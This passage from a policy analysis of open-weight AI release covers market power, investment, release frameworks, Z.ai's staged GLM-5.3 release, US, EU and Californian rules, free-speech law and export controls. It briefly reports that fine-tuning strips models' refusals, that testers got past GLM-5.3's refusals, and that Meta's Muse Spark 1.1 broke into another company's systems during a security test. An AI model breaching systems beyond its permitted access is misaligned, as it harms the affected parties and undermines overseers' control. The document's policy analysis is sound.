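If only a few companies have the strongest models, they could charge high prices, decide which uses to allow and gain great influence over governments. A government that controlled those companies could have even more power. Brookings worries that a few dominant closed developers could also shape regulation to keep competitors out. In *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, an Interconnects interview prompted by a legal dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, Lambert expects governments to question their dependence on such companies as AI becomes more powerful.

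The argument about concentration of power comes closest to requiring open weights at or near the frontier, because power depends on having better technology than others. Vetted access might make the problem worse, since somebody has to choose who gets it. But open models can limit a leader's advantage without being the best. Lambert wants the best models to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear, and thinks open models would still reduce the concentration of power. A six-month lead is much less worrying than a permanent one, unless a company could use that time to get irreversibly ahead.

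Access to the same weights does not make people equally powerful. A company with 100,000 servers can run far more copies of a model than a university with ten. Alexander points out that people can use an open model without being able to improve it as a frontier laboratory could. Open release also does not stop a government from keeping a stronger model secret. Amodei most fears that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression, and he considers it irrelevant to this danger whether those models have open weights. Such a state could also use every open model that others publish.

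Open release protects people best against a company that withdraws its service or abuses its market position, and much less against a government that has both a secret model and enormous computing power.

### Where users would go instead

A restriction can also move people to places with less supervision. Just Security warns that if American companies stopped publishing weights, people elsewhere would build on Chinese models. Dean Ball, of OpenAI, writes that scaring large American cloud companies away from hosting Chinese models would "just drive startups to sketchier providers" (post on X, reproduced in full in onusoz, 2026). Such providers might keep a start-up's data less secure and do less to detect misuse.

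The loss of supervision matters more if more users move to obscure hosts. Civitai's ban on models of real people still hurt the makers of sexual deepfakes, even though users moved many of the models to Hugging Face. A company that mainly wants convenience will probably accept a legal alternative. People are most likely to move to an obscure host if they have a strong reason to use a particular model, such as its low price or its usefulness for crime. Governments should therefore count the loss of supervision as a drawback of restricting release, but not assume that every user would move.

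### Whether open weights discourage investment

Ball also makes an economic argument against open weights. In the same post, written the day after Kimi K3's launch, he calls them "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI progress by discouraging investment. He thinks a world dominated by open models could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service. He is not calling for a ban, and says he might accept the open release of models as risky as K3.

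Ball explains his reasoning about investment more clearly in an earlier essay about government delays to closed models, which Willison (2026) quotes. He argues that laboratories have only a few months after a release to earn good profits before competitors catch up and margins shrink. A strong open model can shorten that period. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and earns $500 million a month after running costs until a free equivalent appears, then $100 million a month after that.

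| Free equivalent appears after | Earnings in the first six months | Earnings minus training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $3.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 3 months | $1.8 billion | −$0.2 billion |

With the shorter lag, investors might not pay for the next model. Strict vetting could also discourage investment because, as Ball observes in the same essay, nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred companies a government approves.

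Stout replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. Linux, the free operating system, copied many functions of Windows, yet it became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing, and companies made money from products built on it. Stout argues that free models are little threat if customers keep paying for frontier ones, and that customers who switch have decided the extra quality isn't worth the price.

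This reply overlooks a third possibility, that customers may value better models but still choose a free copy of an older one, leaving nobody to pay for the next. Governments grant patents to deal with the same problem. Linux is also an imperfect precedent, because its programmers could improve it gradually without first spending billions on a training run. However, Ball doesn't estimate how much investment open weights prevent, and companies selling closed models also reduce each other's margins.

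Lambert agrees with Ball that open models leave closed laboratories with less profit to reinvest and make investors value them less, though he doesn't expect this to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He welcomes the result because AI would spread more widely through the economy and society would have more time to solve the problems of new capabilities.

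Many people at the leading laboratories also want the option of slower progress. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of 28 July described by Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. For people who share their concern, a modest fall in investment might be a benefit of open release. But it would be a crude way to slow progress, since laboratories with less money might cut safety research first.

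### Who gains from a restriction

Critics suspect that closed developers want restrictions because open models threaten their business. Stout writes that a ban would give a small group of American companies a legally protected advantage. Uren cites an anonymous source close to the Trump administration, who told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. The source does not name the laboratories.

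Anthropic drew particular suspicion because it did not sign the industry letter. Amodei acknowledges that stopping American businesses from using open models would protect companies like his from competition, but says this has never been his goal. He also argues that such a ban would do little for safety, because legitimate American businesses are seldom the ones likely to misuse a model. Still, the chip controls and distillation crackdown he supports would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

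The signatories have commercial interests too. *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, an investor's defence of open models from Foundation Capital, explains that a model is the product for a few laboratories but a cost or a component for almost everyone else. Most signatories would therefore gain from cheaper models, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run them. OpenAI and Google also signed, even though they sell closed models. This is evidence against the idea that all closed developers want a ban, but it is weak evidence because signing a letter is easy. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

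### Restricting now or later

Alexander is neutral on open weights and doubts that they can last, but he thinks campaigning for an early ban would fail and would use up political influence that safety advocates need for other causes. He expects governments to act quickly after the first serious incident, such as a hack that costs billions of dollars or a small biological attack. Until then, he argues, society can benefit from open models and find out whether their supporters are right about defence.

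Waiting for a first incident before restricting releases would be a good strategy if governments could then undo earlier releases, but a ban at that point would stop only new models. Waiting therefore makes more sense for cyberattacks, where early incidents are likely to be limited, than for biology. Alexander accepts that AI might go from helping bioterrorists slightly to helping them enormously before any of them had tried an attack small enough to serve as a warning.

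## Rules on who may release what

The sixth premise of the argument for restriction is that governments and developers can make a restriction work. Someone first has to decide which weights are too dangerous to publish, and now the developer nearly always decides alone. Özcan and colleagues complained in 2025 that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

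### A framework for developers

In November 2026 Tse and colleagues published a detailed set of rules written specifically for open-weight models. It builds on an earlier framework for all frontier models by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which defines red lines (unacceptable outcomes) and yellow lines (early warnings that a model is approaching them). Many of the precautions in that framework, such as checking customers' identities and filtering their requests, only work while the developer controls access. For open weights, Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to consider four dimensions together:

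- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and under what supervision.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm with it, from criminals to careless operators.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that would make a particular harm possible.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society could withstand the harm and recover from it.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of that risk society can absorb. A model crosses a threshold when the risk exceeds what society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous one year could be acceptable the next if, for example, DNA manufacturers began screening orders.

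Tse and colleagues set lower capability thresholds for open models than for hosted ones because a hosted service has protections that a download lacks. They distinguish four kinds of user: ordinary people who copy published jailbreaks, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's own. A hosted service can block some of these users, but all of them can download published weights, and the most skilled can share their modified versions with the rest.

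The developer then assigns the model to one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if others remove the safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further precautions | Releases in stages, or limits access to vetted researchers, approved users or a hosted service |
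| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

### One model in three zones

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 100 hacking tasks, with its yellow line set at 30 tasks and its red line at 60. These numbers are invented because Tse and colleagues prefer an overall judgement to a separate test for each dimension.

As a hosted service with filters and account monitoring, the model is in the green zone because outsiders can get it to complete only 10 tasks. Without the filters but with its trained refusals, it completes 20. After a skilled team removes the refusals, fine-tunes the model and gives it better tools, it completes 45, so it is in the yellow zone as a download.

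Modification raised the score from 20 to 45, a factor of 2.25. If it raised a similar open model's score by the same factor, that model would reach the yellow line of 30 once it could complete about 13 tasks as released (30 ÷ 2.25), so 13 would be the lower threshold. The developer can compare the unmodified score with 13 or the modified score with 30, but comparing the modified score with 13 would count the loss of the safeguards twice.

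The developer gives security companies access for three months. If they fix enough software flaws, the developer might raise its yellow line to 50 and publish the weights. But if a tester finds a better way to fine-tune the model and gets it to complete 65 tasks, the model enters the red zone and the developer suspends the release. If somebody discovered that method a month after publication, the model would also be in the red zone, but the developer could no longer withhold it. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that only "ecosystem-level responses" would remain, which might include warning hosting sites and fixing vulnerable software.

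The framework's main weakness is that the developer sets the limits and decides when to change them, even though it may profit from releasing the model. Tse and colleagues recommend outside audits for open models that are more capable than the best closed models, but most open models are not. They also list several ways to release a model in stages but don't specify what evidence should end each stage.

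### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai, which helped write the framework, had already tried a staged release that summer. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The reason was the model's skill at hacking. Z.ai had trained it to find software flaws, but it also got better at exploiting them, scoring 54% on ExploitBench compared with GLM-5.2's 24%. In its model card for GLM-5.3, Z.ai writes that this capability "developed faster than we expected". A developer that can't predict what a model will learn has to make the final decision about release after training, when it has already spent most of the money.

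Z.ai first had selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that other customers could use the model through Z.ai's hosted service, but only vetted partners could use its most sensitive exploit features. Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026) reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, without the permissive MIT licence used for GLM-5.2 but under a different one.

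Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia works with Z.ai, so he is not neutral, but the delay was a change of practice. Moonshot had also waited 11 days before publishing Kimi K3's weights, but did not present the wait as a safety measure.

Two weeks is long enough to run tests but not to repair much software. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives those companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In April, Z.ai's competitor Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, Fasano and colleagues report. This gave defenders a longer head start of over four months before the weights of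 Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities, became public.

Publication also ended the restrictions on exploit features. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the companies' most capable hacking models. Axios notes that Z.ai acknowledged it would lose control over how people modified and used the model. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai still published the weights, and soon afterwards the model's Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions.

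A staged release only protects people if some test result would make the developer stop. Z.ai announced the length of the delay in advance, so it probably expected to publish unless something went badly wrong. The delay may still have improved the model's refusals, although Fasano and colleagues got past them in most of their simulated attacks.

### Who should judge the model

The tiered scheme that Özcan and colleagues proposed for the Centre for Future Generations would give the developer less discretion. Companies and their investors would build models, AI safety institutes and independent experts would assess them and define thresholds, and governments would enforce the rules. Under this scheme, Z.ai could not have been the only judge of whether GLM-5.3 was ready.

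They also put the burden of proof on the developer, who would need credible evidence that the risks can be mitigated. Tse and colleagues let a developer weigh the added risk against the benefits and society's defences, and accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. The two schemes could lead to different decisions about the hypothetical model that completes 45 tasks. Under Tse and colleagues' scheme, better defences might be enough to justify release. On a strict reading of the other scheme, the developer would have to show that its precautions work after release, which current safeguards against hacking can't do.

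Outside assessors reduce the conflict of interest, but they need access to the weights, enough time and the authority to delay a release. Government institutes already have much of the expertise. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September, almost three weeks after the weights came out. An assessment that late can warn defenders but can't inform the decision to release the weights.

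### Federal policy in the United States

In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models. In July 2024 the NTIA, the department's agency for telecommunications and internet policy, advised against restricting open models for the time being. It considered the evidence too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the models by collecting evidence and comparing it with agreed warning signs, and that it keep the ability to act.

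This was reasonable advice for the models of 2024, but its value depended on continued monitoring. In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the order that had prompted the study.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of advanced models. Companies can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the programme amounts to compulsory licensing. Within weeks of the order, the government forced Claude Fable 5 offline, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

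Open-weight models are apparently exempt from the White House's AI vetting framework. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption in August, citing three people familiar with the policy. The White House had not published the framework, and in October Conner still found it unclear which models it covered.

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) attributes the reported exemption of open models from the review partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. They had been fighting a possible ban on Chinese open models. MacCarthy also opposes a ban, but he sees no reason to exempt open models from safety tests. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to publish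 the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported exemption, that plan would excuse Meta from the review.

Reviewing open models is useful even though users can remove the safeguards afterwards, because reviewers can remove them first and test what is left, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply to people who think such reviews are pointless, which is that fine-tuning can remove a closed model's safeguards too. Closed developers, however, keep some control over fine-tuning. Because an open model's safeguards are easy to remove and its release can't be undone, this testing should happen before publication. As reported, however, the policy covers only models that a developer could still withdraw, which leaves out open models.

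### The Senate draft and the safe harbour

Senate negotiators are working on a law with more force. According to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

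The bill would cover models with "the most advanced capabilities", and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. If the final text defines "advanced" relative to the best model of the day, it may exclude most open models however dangerous they become. An open model that stayed five months behind the best would never count as one of the most advanced, but it would still reach every level of danger five months later. A fixed threshold, such as the ability to break into a defended company network without help, would avoid this problem. Congress would have to update the tests over time, but it would not have to lower the standard whenever a closed developer pulled further ahead.

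The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, proposes that Congress grant laboratories a safe harbour from antitrust law if they promise to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. Leading American laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models.

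The safe harbour would protect companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate with each other, but not from lawsuits over harm caused by their open models. Models would be evaluated before publication, which is an advantage over most existing rules. But evaluators might feel pressure to approve a model if the company's antitrust protection depended on releasing it as promised. Congress could reduce that pressure by letting a company keep its protection if its model failed the evaluation. The bargain would not affect developers that don't want the protection, including the Chinese developers that publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

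### Duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act sets looser requirements for open models up to a certain level of risk. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open licence, along with information on the model's design and use, is exempt from this requirement. It still needs a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of its training data.

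A model loses the exemption if it poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the weights are public. The 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but did not change this distinction between ordinary and systemic-risk models.

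California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law covers publishing weights because its definition of deployment includes giving others a model to modify or copy.

| Rule | Threshold | What the developer must do | Timing |
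|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ordinary open model | General-purpose model below the systemic-risk level | Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | When the model enters the EU market |
| AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or the Commission designates the model | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents and prevent theft | Notification within two weeks of reaching the threshold, possibly during training; the other duties apply from market entry |
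| SB 53, all frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents | Transparency report before or at release; incidents usually within 15 days |
| SB 53, large frontier developers | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise assessments of catastrophic risk | Summary before or at release |

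Neither law requires a developer to get permission before publishing weights. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to comply with the Act, agree to assess systemic risks before a model enters the market and to report to the Commission's AI Office. In California, a developer could publish its transparency report and its weights together, leaving nobody time to respond to the report before the release.

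SB 53 settles what information a developer may disregard when it assesses catastrophic risk, a question many companies leave open. The developer may disregard information that is publicly available from other sources, unless the only other source is an AI model. It can therefore exclude textbook information from its risk estimate, but it can't excuse dangerous answers by arguing that an earlier open model would have given the same ones.

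The thresholds are harder to defend. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion weights per token. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per weight per token, so the model would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's presumption of systemic risk, and ten times as many to reach California's threshold. Z.ai reported training GLM-5, the first model in the series, on 28.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Later training may have taken GLM-5.3 past the EU threshold, but almost certainly not past California's.

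Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion weights per token, would reach the European limit after training on about 16 trillion tokens, roughly what Moonshot used for the smaller Kimi K2. It therefore probably exceeds the limit, while GLM-5.3 may not, even though GLM-5.3 did much better on ExploitBench. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if it is below the limit. SB 53 gives California's regulators no such power over individual models.

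The AI Act also does little about people who alter a model after release. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a model takes on the provider's duties only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals uses a tiny fraction of that compute, so someone who does this would usually not become a provider under the rule.

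### Whether weights are speech

Courts might strike down an American law against publishing weights, and the outcome depends largely on whether they count weights as speech. The First Amendment makes it especially hard for the government to require permission before somebody speaks or publishes, a requirement lawyers call a prior restraint.

The closest precedents come from the export controls on encryption software in the 1990s. Philip Karn, an engineer, wanted to export a book that contained encryption code and a disk with the same code. Officials allowed the book but not the disk, and in 1996 a federal court in Washington upheld their decision. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a program, and in 1999 an appeals court panel ruled in his favor. It held that source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, was protected expression.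 It struck down the licensing rules because they gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection.

The court later withdrew that ruling to hear the case again, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In 2000 another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. But in 2001, in a case about software that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, a third court decided that the government could restrict code because of what it does, even though code also expresses ideas. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for encryption code or for model weights.

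Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions to a machine. Programmers use source code to explain methods to each other, but nobody can read a trillion weights and learn an idea from them. An opposing article in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and deserve the strongest First Amendment protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It does not regard a chatbot's answers as communication from one human to another, but accepts that some restrictions on weights could be unconstitutional.

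In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) concentrates on what models produce. He argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design safeguards. This is a good argument against a law that forbids models to express certain opinions, but it is less persuasive against a rule on models that can break into computer networks, because the government would then be concerned with what the model can do rather than the views it expresses. A restriction on foreign weights could still be challenged under the right to receive information, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1965 for political mail from abroad.

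Rozenshtein's distinction seems the stronger one for hacking ability, but a court could easily disagree. Mark and Scher also think in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights, but they still describe restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint. Vagle concludes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech.

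*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship, indicates what those protections could be. The Court ruled that a state board could require films to be submitted before they were shown only if it decided quickly and either approved the film or went to court. The board also had to prove its case, and that court had to rule promptly. The Supreme Court has since been less strict about permits that have nothing to do with content, but a scheme that met the *Freedman* conditions would be much easier to defend.

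For model weights, Congress could publish a list of dangerous capabilities and the tests for them, limit the review to 30 days, and require written reasons for any refusal. To block a release for longer, the agency would have to persuade a judge. The reported Senate bill would instead leave it to the company to go to court, which would cost the government less but give the company less protection.

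Congress would also have to decide what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Letting the developer publish could allow an irreversible release just because an official was slow, while making the developer wait could let the agency block a model indefinitely by doing nothing. *Freedman* suggests a compromise, because it allows a short restraint that preserves the existing situation until a court decides, which for weights would mean keeping them private.

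The export control directive against Anthropic in June had few of these protections. Rozenshtein calls it a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, but he also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. That protection also matters to developers of open models, because they often compete with companies that have more influence in Washington.

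### Which rules act in time

Nobody can reliably withdraw published weights, so a rule on open release is most useful if it applies before publication and gives someone the power to block the release. The table compares the options on both points.

| Option | Applies before the weights are public? | Who could stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues' zones | Yes | The developer |
| Özcan and colleagues' tiers | Yes | Governments, if they adopt the scheme |
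| US voluntary review | Reportedly not for open models | Nobody, if the exemption holds |
| Draft Senate bill | Yes, for the models it covers | The government, subject to a court challenge |
| Safe harbour | Yes, for laboratories that join | The independent evaluators |
| EU AI Act | Partly | The Commission can demand restrictions, but has no system of prior approval |
| SB 53 | Barely, since the report can appear on release day | The developer |

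The AI Act's recall power and the shutdown duty in California's vetoed SB 1047 do poorly on this test because neither could retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. The Senate bill does best in theory, but only if it covers dangerous open models that are not among the most advanced.

A well-timed decision can still be wrong. The order against Fable 5, for example, rested on a finding that Anthropic considered minor. Officials could make similar mistakes about open releases, as could developers who are eager to publish. Wrongly delaying a model for 30 days makes its users wait a month, while wrongly publishing one may be impossible to undo. This difference justifies a short compulsory review of open models above a fixed level of capability, even if the reviewers sometimes make mistakes. It does not justify an indefinite ban, which would do more harm the longer it lasted.

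## Whether one country can limit the spread

A review before publication applies only to developers who are required to submit to it. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where neither Congress nor the European Commission can stop an upload, and Americans and Europeans can download them as easily as anyone else. The sixth premise therefore also depends on whether restrictions in some countries can limit which models people can download anywhere.

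### One release is enough

If five developers can each build a model with some dangerous ability, the public has such a model as soon as any one of them publishes. If each independently holds back with a probability of 0.9, the chance that all five do is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

| Number of capable developers | Nobody publishes, if each holds back with probability 0.9 | Nobody publishes, if each holds back with probability 0.99 |
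|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |

If three of the five developers are Chinese and two are American, a perfectly effective American ban would raise the chance that nobody publishes from 59% to 73% (0.9^3), while an equally effective Chinese ban would raise it to 81% (0.9^2). This calculation overstates the effect of the American ban, because Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek normally publish their strongest models. If each Chinese developer held back with a probability of only 0.3, the American ban would raise the chance from 2.2% to 2.7%.

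The assumption that developers decide independently is wrong, because developers in the same country answer to the same government and all of them watch their competitors. If all five always made the same decision, the chance that nobody publishes would be 90%. But one developer's release can also lead others to publish. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Z.ai's flagship model was closed in 2024. According to Li Zixuan, Z.ai's director of product, the release of DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind about openness.

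A restriction that fails to prevent a release may still delay it. Suppose five developers would publish equally dangerous models in months 0, 3, 5, 8 and 14. A rule that binds only the first developer delays the first release by three months, and one that binds the first three delays it by eight. Suppose also that each month of public availability adds 0.1 percentage points of risk until defences are ready. If they are ready by month 9, an eight-month delay cuts the added risk from 0.9 points to 0.1. If they are not ready until month 24, as might happen in biology, the same delay cuts it from 2.4 points to 1.6. The reduction is 0.8 points in both cases, but much more risk remains where defences are slow.

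### "If we do not release, others will"

Developers who say that their own release adds no harm are right only if somebody else can build an equally dangerous model, is willing to publish it and will do so soon. When Amazon published Ergo in December 2026, the weights of a stronger Moonshot model had been public for almost four weeks, so keeping Ergo private would have denied attackers very little.

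Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. If it had published the weights in April because others would eventually release a similar model, attackers would have had a model of that kind more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights appeared. That excuse is therefore weakest for the leading developer, whose decision matters most.

Capable rivals don't always release their models' weights either. Cheung and Wang note that ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and that Alibaba has held back Qwen 3 Max while releasing most of the Qwen family.

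One argument is that open models will spread around the world whoever makes them, so they should be American. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, and warns that it will otherwise leave the field to China. Safer American models would help companies that want a trustworthy model, and might reduce accidents. They would do little to prevent deliberate misuse, because criminals could still choose a less safe Chinese model.

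### Export controls and published weights

Export controls restrict what people may send abroad or share with foreigners. The American rules don't apply to most software and technology that is "published", meaning available to the public with no restrictions on passing it on. An export licensing requirement is meant to keep something from particular recipients, which it can't do for a file that anyone can download.

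In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the first general export controls on model weights, in a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Exporters would have needed a licence for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule did not cover published weights, because the Commerce Department judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the risks for the time being.

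The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since a hostile government had no reason to steal a model if it could download a better one. This tied American controls to other countries' releases, because whenever a Chinese developer published a stronger open model, American companies could have exported more of their closed weights without a licence.

According to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025), groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation hoped to extend export controls to account for open-source models. Nvidia and Oracle thought the rule already went too far. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang wrote in August 2026 that nothing had replaced it. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic applied export controls to two models, and it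 worked because Anthropic still had the weights.

Washington could remove the exclusion for published weights. American developers would then, in effect, need a licence to publish, which raises constitutional problems. The change would affect Chinese developers less. Hugging Face, an American company, would have to comply, but Chinese developers also post their models on ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba. Cheung and Wang quote two Chinese legal scholars who have noticed this gap in American law and describe Chinese open-weight models as a source of technological spillover that American regulators find hard to block.

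### Chips and rented computers

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Before a model is published, a government can restrict the chips used to train it, the rented data centres that developers can use instead, and the weights. If the developer is Chinese, the American government can restrict only the chips and the data centres. After publication, few chokepoints remain, and a government can mainly put pressure on the cloud companies that run the model for others.

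The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A developer that is short of chips has to wait until better methods make up for them. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Epoch AI's researchers estimated, the wait is roughly:

delay = 8 months × log₂(leader's computing power ÷ follower's computing power)

A developer with a quarter of the leader's computing power would be 16 months behind. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. By this formula, that would put China almost three years behind. Liang put the gap at two years, but the best Chinese open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by only a few months on most tests.

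National totals are a poor guide to a single training run, because American companies use much of their capacity to serve customers and divide the rest among several competing laboratories. Distillation, the developers' own research and chips that reached Chinese companies despite the controls probably also explain some of the difference. The think tank CNAS (2026) accuses Chinese developers of smuggling American-designed chips and using data centres abroad. For years, American rules covered shipping chips to China but generally not renting the same chips to Chinese companies in other countries.

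Chinese companies may also have bought chips through overseas subsidiaries. The Commerce Department has issued guidance to close that loophole for future purchases, including those of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?* Data centres that already have the chips can keep using them, and experts still worry about front companies. The United States has sometimes loosened its controls, as in December 2025, when Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips in China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

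An article in Lawfare calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template" because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of restrictions. It adds that Chinese open-weight models now account for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. They had less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024. But usage depends heavily on price, so it is a poor measure of capability. The gap might also have narrowed faster if Chinese companies could have bought all the chips they wanted. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead so far.

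Chip controls may slow the training of dangerous models, but they also give Chinese developers a reason to publish their models' weights, because they lack the chips to serve every customer themselves. Cheung and Wang add that published weights help Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their products to a popular model.

### Threats over distillation

In July 2026, after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models, the Treasury secretary wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". American companies need a licence to supply controlled goods to foreign organisations on the Entity List. Uren thought at the time the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the list.

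The Commerce Department put Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025. The company has since published GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The listing may have slowed its work or made it more expensive, but it hasn't stopped Z.ai from training strong models or giving them away.

Financial sanctions would be harsher, since they can forbid Americans from doing any business with a company. The government usually imposes them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which exempts "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A company that wanted to keep using Chinese weights could argue that weights are informational materials too.

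Just Security lists other measures that officials floated against Chinese models, including a ban on their use in government systems, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, and the "puzzling idea" of export controls on imports. These would reduce the use of Chinese models by law-abiding Americans, but attackers in other countries could still download the same files.

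China's commerce ministry replied with a statement, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In CSET's summary, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. According to the think tank CEPA, the American companies that signed July's open letter wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for cases of unlawful copying.

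Relations then improved somewhat. After the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods and to start talks on AI, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so if the July threats were meant to discourage Chinese developers from publishing, they had not worked by then.

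### Why Beijing has allowed open releases

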